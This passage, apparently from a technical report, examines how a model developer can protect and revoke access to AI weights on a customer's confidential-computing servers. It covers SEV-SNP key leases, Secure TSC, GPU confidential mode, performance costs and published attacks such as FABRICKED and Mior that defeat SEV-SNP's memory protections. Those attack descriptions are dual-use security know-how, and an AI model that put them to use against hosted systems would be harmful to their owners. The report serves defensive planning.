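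The hypervisor needs an extra command, SNP_PAGE_RECLAIM, to unlock pages that the secure processor has locked. According to AMD's firmware specification, this command moves a firmware or metadata page into a state called Reclaim, and RMPUPDATE can then return it to the hypervisor. If a guest page was locked on its way to disk, the command turns it back into an ordinary page of the same guest. The command rejects a live guest's context page, which holds the guest's keys and settings, so the hypervisor has to end the guest to recover that page.

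### Destroying the guest's memory key

Ending a guest makes everything it left in main memory unreadable. Suppose the customer wants to shut down the guest in the example, which uses ASID 15. In AMD's specification, the order is:

1. The hypervisor calls SNP_DECOMMISSION on the guest's context page. The secure processor marks ASID 15 as not runnable, notes which cores still have to clear their caches, and turns the context page into an ordinary firmware page. The guest can't run again.
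2. The hypervisor runs an instruction called WBINVD on each of those cores. This writes changed data back to memory, encrypted, and empties the caches.
3. The hypervisor calls SNP_DF_FLUSH. The secure processor checks that every core on its list has run WBINVD, then empties the write buffers in the data fabric, the chip's internal network.
4. The hypervisor takes back the guest's memory with RMPUPDATE, after SNP_PAGE_RECLAIM where a page is locked.
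5. The hypervisor can now use SNP_ACTIVATE to give ASID 15 to a new guest, whose memory key replaces the old one in the key slot.

Access ends at the first step. The flush keeps the next guest under ASID 15 from reading weights left in the caches. The hypervisor can't skip it, because SNP_ACTIVATE fails if a flush is outstanding. The command also fails if the RMP still assigns any page to that ASID.

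The specification's description of SNP_DECOMMISSION does not include erasing the memory key from the controller's key slot. This is reasonable because the controller still needs the key at this stage to encrypt data leaving the caches. A later activation overwrites the slot, and the command that shuts down SEV-SNP on the whole server clears the keys. A copy of the key may therefore stay in the chip for a while after the guest has ended, but no guest can run under it.

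The customer can't bring the guest back from a saved copy of its context page either. Only one command creates a context page, and it generates a new random memory key each time. Old ciphertext from the guest's memory would decrypt to junk under the new key.

Intel's TDX has a similar sequence. The hypervisor clears the guest's virtual processors from the cores, writes back the caches, asks the TDX module to free the guest's key identifier, and reclaims the pages. As on AMD chips, the identifier becomes available to another guest only after the caches are clean.

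No setting in the guest's policy lets the guest's owner forbid any of this. So the customer can always stop the model, even though the design keeps the customer from reading it.

### Leases on the weight key

The developer can refuse to release the next key, but it can't directly stop a guest that is already running. It could build a remote stop command into the guest's software, but the command would have to pass through the customer's hypervisor, which could drop it.

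A lease avoids this problem because the guest stops unless it hears from the broker. The guest gets permission to hold the weight key for a fixed time and must renew it before the time runs out. If the customer blocks the renewal messages, the guest stops just as it would after a refusal. With a 60-minute lease, revocation works like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The broker checks the guest's attestation report, releases the weight key and grants a lease until 13:00. |
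| 12:05 | The developer decides to revoke access and tells the broker to refuse renewal. The guest keeps answering prompts. |
| 12:50 | The guest asks to renew. The broker refuses. |
| 13:00 | The lease ends. The guest's software stops the model and wipes the key and the weights. |

The customer gets 55 more minutes of service after the developer's decision. A cooperative customer could have decommissioned the guest at 12:06.

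If a lease lasts L minutes and the guest renews it every R minutes, shutdown comes between L − R and L minutes after the decision to revoke access. If the decision comes at a random moment, the average delay is L − R/2. A 60-minute lease renewed every 50 minutes gives a delay of 10 to 60 minutes, with an average of 35. A 10-minute lease renewed every 5 minutes cuts the average delay to 7.5 minutes.

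Shorter leases make the service less reliable. The guest can keep running through a broker outage of up to L − R minutes, measured from the moment it tries to renew. That is 10 minutes in the first case and 5 in the second. The guest also has to contact the broker 288 times a day in the second case, compared with about 29 in the first. Customers who pay for a dependable service will therefore want longer leases than developers who are worried about misuse.

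The lease works only if the guest's code enforces it. SEV-SNP does not connect the broker's refusal to the guest's memory key, so the processor will keep running a guest whose lease has ended. The developer has to put the lease check in the measured image, and an attacker who takes over the guest's software after launch could disable the check.

The code also has to delete the weight key, stop the model, and erase the plaintext weights from memory. Deleting the key alone is not enough, because the guest needs it only to decrypt the model file and can answer prompts without it once the weights are in memory.

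A guest that stores the weight key could also keep access after its lease expires. SEV-SNP lets a guest request a derived key from the secure processor, which it can use to encrypt secrets on disk and read them after a restart. The secure processor calculates the derived key from a root key, such as the chip's signing key, and facts about the guest, so a later guest with the same facts on the same chip can get the same key. If the developer's software saved the weight key this way to speed up restarts, the customer could disconnect the server from the network and keep restarting the guest without contacting the broker.

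A firmware update would not close this route. AMD lets the chip recalculate its keys for earlier firmware versions so that guests can carry their secrets forward. The developer should therefore have the software fetch the weight key from the broker at every start and never store it.

### Pausing the guest or changing its clock

A lease that ends at 13:00 depends on the guest having the correct time. Virtual machines ordinarily get the time from the hypervisor, which belongs to the customer in this example.

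Suppose the customer pauses the guest at 12:30 and resumes it at 15:30, adjusting its clock to hide the gap. The guest's clock still reads 12:30, so the guest keeps serving until 16:00. The customer gets no more than the 60 minutes the lease allowed, but half of that time comes hours after the developer expected the model to be off. Slowing the clock is worse, because it gives the customer more than 60 minutes. If the clock runs at half speed, the lease lasts until 14:00. A customer who keeps setting the clock back can make the lease last indefinitely.

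AMD's answer is an optional feature called Secure TSC. The time-stamp counter (TSC) is a counter in the processor that rises at a steady rate. Normally the hypervisor can change how a guest sees it by scaling the count or adding an offset. With Secure TSC, the secure processor sets both values and puts them in the guest's protected register page. The scale is:

scale = frequency requested for the guest ÷ mean native frequency of the chip

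If the chip's counter runs at 2.5 GHz and the hypervisor requested 2 GHz, the scale is 0.8. The counter keeps rising while the guest is paused, so the guest resumed at 15:30 would detect that its lease had ended.

The guest can enforce a 60-minute limit by counting clock ticks, without using the time of day. At 2 GHz, 60 minutes is 7.2 × 10^12 ticks. The guest can record the counter when it sends its request to the broker and stop when that many ticks have passed. It should count from the request because the customer controls when the reply arrives. If the guest counted from the reply, the customer could hold the reply back from 12:00 until 18:00 and run the model until 19:00.

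The hypervisor still chooses the requested frequency at launch. A guest that assumed 2 GHz when the customer had asked for 1 GHz would take two hours to count a one-hour lease. The guest should therefore get its clock details from the secure processor, which can send them over their encrypted channel.

The developer must also check that Secure TSC is on. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a guest that supports an optional SEV-SNP feature still boots if the hypervisor leaves that feature off. The switch for Secure TSC is in the initial register page, which the launch measurement covers, so the developer can approve only the measurements of guests that have it on.

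Even with a reliable clock, the guest's code can enforce an expiry time only when it checks the clock. If the customer pauses the guest just after a check, the software may finish one more answer when it resumes, even if access has expired by then. Checking before each answer limits use after expiry to answers already under way.

### Withdrawing trust in a chip or its firmware

A developer may need to cut off servers because of a hardware problem, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. The broker can stop accepting one chip's identifier, any firmware older than a certain version, or a certificate that AMD has revoked. A guest that already has the weight key is unaffected until it next presents an attestation report, so the broker should require a new report at every renewal.

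Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the secure processor's firmware at 12:05, and the developer immediately raises the minimum firmware version. Every server still reporting the old version, including honest customers' servers, loses its model when its lease runs out, within an hour at most.

An honest customer can often avoid an interruption because the hypervisor can replace the secure processor's firmware while guests are running. If the installed version is too old for a live update, the hypervisor has to shut down SEV-SNP first, which ends the guests.

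The new firmware is provisional at first, which lets the hypervisor return to the previous version if something goes wrong. In AMD's example, a server that started with version 1.51.1 installs 1.51.21. The hypervisor can then go back to 1.51.1 or call SNP_COMMIT to make the update permanent.

AMD prevents a dishonest customer from installing the fixed version, renewing the lease, and then returning to the flawed version to attack the guest. It ties the signing key to the committed version, so while the update is provisional, the secure processor signs reports with a key for the old version. A broker that accepts only a signature for the new version therefore forces the customer to commit to that version before renewing the lease. Once the customer commits, the secure processor rejects firmware with a lower security version.

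An attacker may already have used the flaw against a guest that was running before the update, and the guest's memory key stays the same through a live update. The secure processor records the firmware version each guest started under. After a serious flaw, a cautious developer would require a fresh launch, even though this interrupts the service.

New firmware can't repair a chip whose built-in secret has leaked, so the developer has to withdraw trust from that chip altogether.

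Cloud companies can use a different kind of signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives it from a seed that it keeps for each enrolled cloud provider, encrypts it for one particular chip, and sends it to the provider to load. If a developer lost confidence in a provider, it could reject all reports signed with that provider's VLEKs. AMD could also refuse to issue that provider more keys. The customer in the example would normally use the chip's own key, so the developer would have to keep a list of accepted chips.

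The host can also interfere with attestation through a setting that makes the secure processor fill the report's signature field with zeros. The broker will reject such a report and the guest's lease will then run out, so the customer would gain nothing by using this setting.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard meant to let a model's builder control when and where customers can decrypt the weights. The release is a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite.

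The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes a manifest, a file that identifies a particular set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. The builder and the custodian who runs the key broker both sign it. The manifest lists the accepted launch measurements and the hardware evidence the broker requires, which can include evidence from a GPU.

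The first release of the key involves much the same exchange as the one with the developer's broker in the example. The broker also has to be configured in advance to accept only a specific manifest. Otherwise a customer could write a lenient policy, sign it with their own keys and send it with the request.

After receiving the key, the guest must renew its authorisation at a set interval. If the authorisation lapses, the specification requires the guest to stop serving and wipe the key. Siddique says that the deployer must connect this rule to the software that serves the model and to a suitable source of time. He adds that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the memory has been wiped. The manifest therefore specifies how a lease should work, but the developer still has to build the secure clock and the erasure.

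In the example, the custodian's broker decides whether to renew the lease, so a customer who acted as custodian could keep renewing their own. The developer would therefore have to be the custodian as well as the builder, or choose a third party as custodian.

The public tests check the reference software's logic for the manifest's signatures, the release of keys, custody while the model runs, and the history of models derived from other models. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that all 91 tests pass, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 at the suite's four levels. The tests use processor evidence from made-up certificate roots and do not verify GPU signatures.

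Siddique also ran a small demonstration. The broker released a placeholder key to a guest with the approved measurement and refused it to a guest with a changed measurement. Both guests were simulated, and the demonstration loaded no model weights.

OPAQUE says it separately ran the key-release exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. Those runs are better evidence that key release works with real attestation reports. But the runs Pogorelec describes tested key delivery, and a developer concerned with revocation would want a test in which a lease expires on real hardware, with a paused guest and an uncooperative host.

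The manifest also can't detect a stolen hardware key. As Pogorelec notes, a signature made with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip looks the same as a genuine one. The broker would keep renewing the attacker's lease until someone discovered the theft and withdrew trust in the chip.

### Where revocation fails

Destroying the guest's memory key makes data unreadable only in the server's main memory. The guest in the example would copy the weights to a GPU, which has its own memory. AMD's shutdown sequence clears the processor's caches and buffers but includes no step for the GPU. The guest's software can erase the GPU's memory when a lease ends normally. If the host kills the guest suddenly, the software can't do this, and the weights stay on the GPU until something else clears them.

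Another copy of the guest may also be running elsewhere. SEV-SNP supports migration through a migration agent, a second confidential VM that holds the guest's state in transit and controls where it may go. In one form of migration, the original guest stays runnable after the secure processor exports its state, because it has to help send its own memory. A customer who controlled the agent might start a second copy or restore an old one, and ending one guest would not end the other. The secure processor can't export a guest launched without an agent, so the developer should insist on a policy that forbids migration agents.

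Shutting down a guest can leak data. In 2022, Google researchers found that a deactivated AMD guest could reveal launch secrets, the confidential data a guest receives as it starts. The firmware therefore has to check that a guest is active before handling its secrets. In SEV-SNP, the secure processor confirms that a guest has an address space identifier (ASID) before inserting any of its initial pages, including the page containing its communication keys.

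No form of revocation affects plaintext that has already left the guest. If the customer copies the weights at 12:04 and the developer decides to revoke access at 12:05, the official guest stops at 13:00, but the customer still has the copy. A leaked weight key is just as damaging, because the customer already has the encrypted model file and can use the key to decrypt it. The developer can encrypt the next version of the model under a new key, but the old key will still decrypt the old file.

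## Are the weights still protected once they reach a GPU?

Large AI models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, so the weights in the example have to leave the memory that SEV-SNP or TDX protects. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the guest's protection to the GPU. The guest encrypts the weights before sending them, and the GPU blocks the host from accessing the memory where it decrypts them. The mode works only with a confidential VM, because otherwise the host could copy the weights from the guest's memory before they were sent to the GPU.

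NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so even a server with eight of them can't hold the one-terabyte model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found 183 GB usable on a B200, so the model needs at least six of them and in practice a full server of eight. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, observed about 287 GB on a B300, so four would hold the weights and leave about 147 GB for working data.

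### From guest memory to GPU memory

A GPU reads main memory as a network card does, so it can reach only the pages that the guest shares with the host. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how data gets across through a bounce buffer. For the weights, the steps are:

1. The guest uses the weight key to decrypt part of the model file into private pages.
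2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the guest, encrypts those weights again under a session key that only the guest and the GPU hold. It puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the link between the processor and its devices.
4. The copy engine checks the ciphertext for tampering, decrypts it, and writes the weights to the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.

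The link between the guest and the GPU has stronger encryption than the guest's main memory. It uses AES-GCM, which attaches an authentication tag to each message and mixes in a counter that never repeats under the same key. Sending the same weights twice therefore produces different ciphertext, so an attacker can't compare ciphertexts to find repeated values, as in the attacks on SEV-SNP. The guest and the GPU each keep their own count, and a replayed message fails the authentication check because the receiver's counter has advanced.

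The GPU also has to keep the host out of its memory. A host normally controls a GPU through a window of addresses that leads to the GPU's registers and memory. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks most of this window. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested the firewall on an H100 by reading all 4.2 million register positions in the window. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 returned a value. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those 1,042 were harmless and asked the company to explain them.

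Other barriers work inside the GPU. Once the engines that do the model's calculations have used the protected region, they can't access memory outside it. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first.

Trusted I/O would remove the need for bounce buffers. NVIDIA designed Blackwell to support it, but the processor, firmware and drivers must support it too. Linux added the first parts of its support in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid still had to use bounce buffers that June.

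### How the GPU proves itself

The customer controls the setting that turns confidential mode on, and could also install altered firmware or a different GPU. The guest therefore has to check the GPU before sending it anything. Gu and colleagues and NVIDIA's white paper describe the sequence:

1. The GPU resets and starts in confidential mode. Its boot code runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
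2. The driver in the guest and the firmware on the GPU carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives them a shared secret. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, 32 of them for the copy engines.
3. The guest checks the GPU's certificates. The chain runs from the key that signs attestation reports, through an identity key fused into the chip, to NVIDIA's root. The guest uses its own copy of the root certificate and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
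4. The guest requests an attestation report, which has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and compares them with NVIDIA's published reference values.
5. If everything matches, the guest marks the GPU as ready, and the driver starts accepting work.

The shared secret ties the GPU to this guest. The host carries the traffic between them but can't decrypt it or move the session to another GPU.

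The developer still needs to know that the guest made these checks. The developer can put the checking program in the measured image, so that the launch measurement covers it. The key broker could also require the GPU's report alongside the guest's. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) describes a service that verifies the two together before a broker releases the model's key. Both methods depend on the processor's attestation being genuine, and the TEE.Fail attack showed that stolen processor keys can undermine GPU attestation as well.

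The developer's software should rely on the attestation check, not on the ready mark alone. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that a GPU in developer mode has the mark set from the start. That mode keeps the encryption but opens the performance counters, which can reveal what the GPU is doing. The attestation check fails for a GPU in this mode.

### Does the GPU encrypt its own memory?

The H100 keeps the weights behind a firewall but does not encrypt them in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU.

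Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, list unencrypted GPU memory (HBM) among the H100's weaknesses and say that the B100, a Blackwell chip, addresses them. Asad and Grunseid also describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, though their paper measures speed and assumes the security. Yin and Wang say that a firewall protects the B300's memory without encryption, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who studied only the H100.

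NVIDIA's own documents fit Yin and Wang's account better. In the white paper, NVIDIA presents encrypted links between GPUs as Blackwell's addition and never claims that the B200 encrypts its HBM. In the release notes, it says that another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic to "external video memory", but the B200's entry has no such line. The difference makes sense because the RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips outside the GPU package, where someone could attach a probe to the wiring.

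One phrase in the white paper makes it unclear whether GPU memory is encrypted. It mentions keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean keys that encrypt the memory or only keys for moving data in and out. NVIDIA does not clarify this in these documents. The most likely reading is that the B200 and B300 hold weights in HBM as plaintext, and the developer should plan for that.

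A thief would then have to open the GPU package and probe it while it was running. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model, and Gu and colleagues judge that an attack of this kind would probably destroy the chip. The server's main memory is an easier target because its modules plug into sockets. NVIDIA's white paper lists protection against interposers on PCIe and main memory as a goal, but NVIDIA relies on the processor to protect main memory, and AMD does not promise to protect it against interposers.

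### Links between GPUs

A model spread over several GPUs has to pass intermediate results between them constantly. NVIDIA's servers do this over NVLink, a fast connection that runs through switch chips called NVSwitches. The weights mostly stay where the guest loaded them, but someone who recorded each layer's inputs and outputs would have a good start on reconstructing that layer.

On Hopper, a guest can have either one GPU with its NVLink connections disabled or the whole server in a mode called Protected PCIe. In that mode, the guest gets all eight GPUs and all four switches, and traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. The protection depends on no other tenant sharing the links, so it doesn't stop a customer who can open the server from reading the traffic.

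Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. According to a reply to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, dedicated hardware on the chip does this at close to full speed. Software support came later than the hardware. NVIDIA's release notes still limited a confidential virtual machine to one B200 in August 2025, but by mid-2026 Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight.

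| | Hopper | Blackwell B200 and B300 | Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of GPU memory | No | Probably not | NVIDIA promises protection for memory without specifying encryption |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| What a guest can have | One GPU, or all eight | Up to eight GPUs | A domain of up to 72 GPUs |

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, widens the protected area from one server to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 of NVIDIA's Vera processors and the links between them. This would help a developer whose model is too large for one server, but the developer in the example would gain less because the one-terabyte model already fits on eight B200s. NVIDIA's claims about Rubin come from a product page, whereas outside researchers have tested Hopper and Blackwell.

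### What a B300 tenant can't check

Blackwell also lets several tenants share one set of links. On an eight-GPU B300 server, Yin and Wang of the confidential computing company Phala found that the host could divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran two confidential guests at the same time, with two GPUs each. Each guest saw only its own GPUs, and data moved between them at 510 GB/s.

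The host divides up the links with a program called Fabric Manager, which sets the routing tables in the switches. A guest can verify its processor, its GPUs, and the state of the links as they appear from inside the guest. It can't verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the host has configured it, or where the routing tables send its traffic. This problem didn't exist under Hopper's Protected PCIe, which gives the guest the switches along with the GPUs.

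Yin and Wang report a missing check rather than an attack. If NVLink encryption works as intended, a customer who misrouted the traffic would get ciphertext. But the developer would be relying on that encryption alone, with no evidence about the route. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and moving Fabric Manager into its own confidential VM, which guests could attest.

### What researchers found on the H100

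NVIDIA has published little about how confidential mode works inside the GPU, and much of the software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to reconstruct how the mode works. They attached one H100 to a confidential VM on an AMD server, added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, and replaced an encryption library with a version that recorded every call. They then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents, and read the shared buffers from the host as an attacker would.

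They identified six routes by which data travels between the guest and the GPU:

| Route | What the host can learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read the headers and might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | The time a transfer takes can reveal its size |
| Reports of memory faults | The host can see when a fault occurs |
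| Setting up memory shared by processor and GPU | Some queue pointers are exposed, though signatures should block altered commands |
| Wiping GPU memory | The host can read the wipe commands and alter the signal that a wipe has finished |
| CUDA, the software that runs programs on the GPU | Unknown |

None of these leaks exposes weights. The wiping flaw matters most for revocation, because a false completion signal could cause a guest to treat the GPU's memory as clear when it isn't. The flaw seems to occur because the engine that wipes the memory can decrypt messages but can't encrypt its replies. The researchers recommended encrypting the exposed headers and pointers and making transfer times less revealing, and they reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

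Whether CUDA protects data matters most to the developer, because the weights travel through it. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect the right keys but could not follow what it did with them. In later benchmarks, Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB of data from a GPU to a guest and recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB. CUDA therefore appears to encrypt bulk data, though this doesn't show that it protects everything it sends.

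### What the protection costs

Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed because the data there is already in plaintext. Yin and Wang timed large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 1,574 trillion operations a second with confidential mode off and 1,570 trillion with it on. Slowdowns occur when data or commands cross a protected boundary, so their size depends heavily on the workload and the software.

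| Source | Hardware and model | Workload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 32 requests at once, long answers | 1.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | Same | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% less output |
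| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 41-billion-parameter model | Training at 16-bit precision | 13% more time per step |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM software | Text generation with default settings | 13–26% less output |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1–7.5% less output |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 throughput results reach that figure. The average loss was just under 4%.

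The largest slowdowns come from software written for ordinary GPUs. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor may send the GPU many small commands. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One program sent about 185 commands per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a group removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

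Copying data off the GPU also slows confidential mode. Serving software normally copies one step's results off the GPU while it prepares the next, but in confidential mode the copies have to run one at a time. Yin and Wang found that this overlap, vLLM's default setting, saves about 3 milliseconds a step on an ordinary GPU but adds about 4 on a confidential B300. Switching it off raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, still 9% below the 4,522 that the same machine produced without confidential mode. A 30-line change to the software recovered more of the lost output, but the researchers lost access to the machine before they could repeat that test.

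Confidential computing still slows some workloads substantially. Systems that save the intermediate results of earlier conversations in main memory have to copy them back to the GPU, and on the B300 this raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds under default settings. Training is also slower because the GPUs exchange so much data. NVLink encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 10–18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests, and a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

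Splitting a model across servers is harder still, because confidential mode stops a GPU from exchanging data directly with a network card. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 GB/s between confidential H100 servers, compared with 40 GB/s normally. A developer who split the one-terabyte model across two H100 servers would face this limit.

The customer in the example would probably lose a few per cent of output on well-configured Blackwell GPUs, and a third or more with the wrong software. Most of these figures come from companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's come mainly from single runs. But the studies agree on which steps cause the slowdown, and differences in software explain much of the variation in their results.

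### How long the one-terabyte model takes to load

Yin and Wang measured 11.26 GB/s from a confidential guest to a B300 when one program made the transfer in the usual way, and 55.48 GB/s with confidential mode off. For one terabyte:

1,000 GB ÷ 11.26 GB/s ≈ 89 seconds

1,000 GB ÷ 55.48 GB/s ≈ 18 seconds

Asad and Grunseid's figures for the B200 are less consistent. Their detailed tests give about 10 GB/s, or 100 seconds for the model, but elsewhere they report 3.5 GB/s, which would take nearly five minutes.

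Loading software can be far slower than the link. With vLLM's default loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model onto a confidential B300. At that rate, the one-terabyte model would take about 75 minutes. They cut the loading time to 8.4 seconds by preparing several parallel transfer channels in advance. At the faster rate, the larger model would take a little over two minutes.

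Each GPU has its own encrypted session, so eight could load their shares at the same time. At 10 GB/s each, the transfer would take 12.5 seconds if the rest of the server kept up. None of these estimates includes the time to start the guest, and those based on raw link rates also exclude the time to read the model file and decrypt it with the weight key.

This loading delay occurs only once per launch, because the weights then stay on the GPU. If a developer demanded a fresh launch after a security flaw was found, the customer's service would be down for minutes with a good loader, but could be down for over an hour with the default one.

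### Other AI accelerators

Much less is public about other companies' accelerators. Gu and colleagues call NVIDIA's design the first commercial one for confidential GPUs, and mention research prototypes for other kinds of AI chips.

Google announced in 2025 that its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on its TPUs inside hardware-secured enclaves. This protects users' data while Google runs its own models, which is a different task from protecting a developer's weights on someone else's server. Amazon said in 2024 that it planned to extend the encrypted data path of its Nitro servers to its Trainium2 chips. AMD's processors support Trusted I/O, but that doesn't mean AMD's own GPUs can protect weights.

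Before sending the weight key to a server with any of these chips, the developer would need the vendor to show that the accelerator can attest its firmware, encrypt its link to the guest, and keep the host out of its memory. If any of these protections were missing, the customer might be able to read the weights as soon as they left the guest.

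## How have these protections been broken by software?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least eight attacks on SEV-SNP that require no tampering with the processor or the memory modules. Depending on the attack, a malicious host can read a guest's memory, alter it, or forge its attestation report. The attacker must control the hypervisor, and in some cases also the BIOS. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand an attacker who controls both, as the customer in the example does.

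### The page that most attacks aim for

The secure processor keeps a record of each guest in a context page in ordinary memory. The page holds the guest's launch measurement and the setting that controls whether the host may debug the guest. If debugging is on, the hypervisor can have the secure processor decrypt or overwrite any of the guest's pages. If an attacker replaces the measurement, the secure processor signs a report describing software that the guest isn't running.

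The secure processor encrypts the context page, and the RMP stops the hypervisor from writing to it. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) points out that the page has no other integrity check, so an attacker who gets past the RMP doesn't need the encryption key. Altered ciphertext decrypts to random bits, so the debug setting is switched on about half the time, and the guest can't detect failed attempts. The attacker can also copy ciphertext from an approved guest's record to give a malicious guest the approved measurement.

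The developer's attestation checks can miss that debugging was switched on. Suppose the key broker confirms at 12:00 that debugging is off and releases the weight key. At 12:01 the customer switches debugging on and reads the guest's memory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker pauses the guest before doing this and restores the original context page afterwards. A new report at 12:50, when the guest renews its lease, would therefore show debugging off again.

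### Interfering with the RMP at start-up

RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior all broke the assumption that the host can't interfere while the secure processor fills in the RMP.

RMPocalypse used the gap that Schlüter and Shinde found in the temporary barriers around the table. The barriers block the main cores' writes at the memory controllers, but they don't remove data already waiting in the cores' caches. After the secure processor lifts the barriers, that data can still be written to memory. The RMP check doesn't catch it, because the check happens before data enters the cache. A single 8-byte write can compromise the whole table by changing an entry that protects the others.

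One attack on AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips needed control of the hypervisor and worked every time. Researchers used it to read and alter guest memory, forge attestation reports and restore old register contents. In October, The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had released fixes.

Fabricked exploited the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the smaller chips inside a modern AMD server processor. The fabric carries every memory request, including those from the secure processor. The BIOS sets up part of the fabric's routing, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices the board has.

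AMD locks the routing rules for main memory, so the BIOS can't change them. But when a request came from the secure processor, the fabric applied the rules for devices first, and a malicious BIOS could leave the device rules unlocked. Schlüter and colleagues used this to divert the secure processor's writes while it filled in the RMP. The secure processor reported success, but the table in memory still held whatever the hypervisor had put there.

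The researchers ran the debugging attack 1,006 times on an EPYC server. It took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds to succeed. Forging the launch measurement worked every time. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the public disclosure to April 2026, about eight months after the researchers told AMD. AMD has since fixed the flaw.

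Some motherboards accept only a BIOS signed by the manufacturer, which would make Fabricked harder to carry out. The researchers chose a board without this restriction. SEV-SNP doesn't require it, and the customer in the example could choose a similar board.

Mior also misdirected the secure processor's writes, but to a device the attacker controlled. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers used a graphics card because they believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them. The card could return the expected values, so start-up finished without an error while part of the real RMP stayed uninitialised.

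The team tested Mior on one Zen 5 chip, an EPYC 9135. They switched on debugging in all 1,000 attempts and could then read and alter the guest's memory. In a separate test, a malicious guest produced reports that described a harmless guest. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on. It doesn't stop the first attack because the debugging commands give the hypervisor plaintext.

The Mior attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. A customer who runs AI models could easily find a suitable card. *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls the attack software-only because it doesn't require tampering with the chip or its memory. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected, but they could not test them because they had no machines of those generations with a BIOS they could change.

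AMD lists secure-processor firmware, dated 12 August 2026, to address the Mior attack. AMD planned to send server makers the matching platform firmware in December, a month after the attack received wide publicity. Mior is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior.

### Misleading the secure processor after start-up

BreakFAST and Staleus attack the secure processor while it does routine work for the hypervisor. The secure processor's firmware assumes that a request addressed to main memory will reach main memory, and that the secure processor will see the same contents there as the main cores do.

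BreakFAST broke the first assumption. AMD's chips contain small internal components with their own address ranges, and the hypervisor can move some of those ranges so that they overlap with main memory. When the secure processor then writes to an address that its checks identify as memory, the fabric delivers the write to the component instead, with the secure processor's privileges, which are the highest on the chip. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because the attacker gets a more privileged program to misuse its authority.

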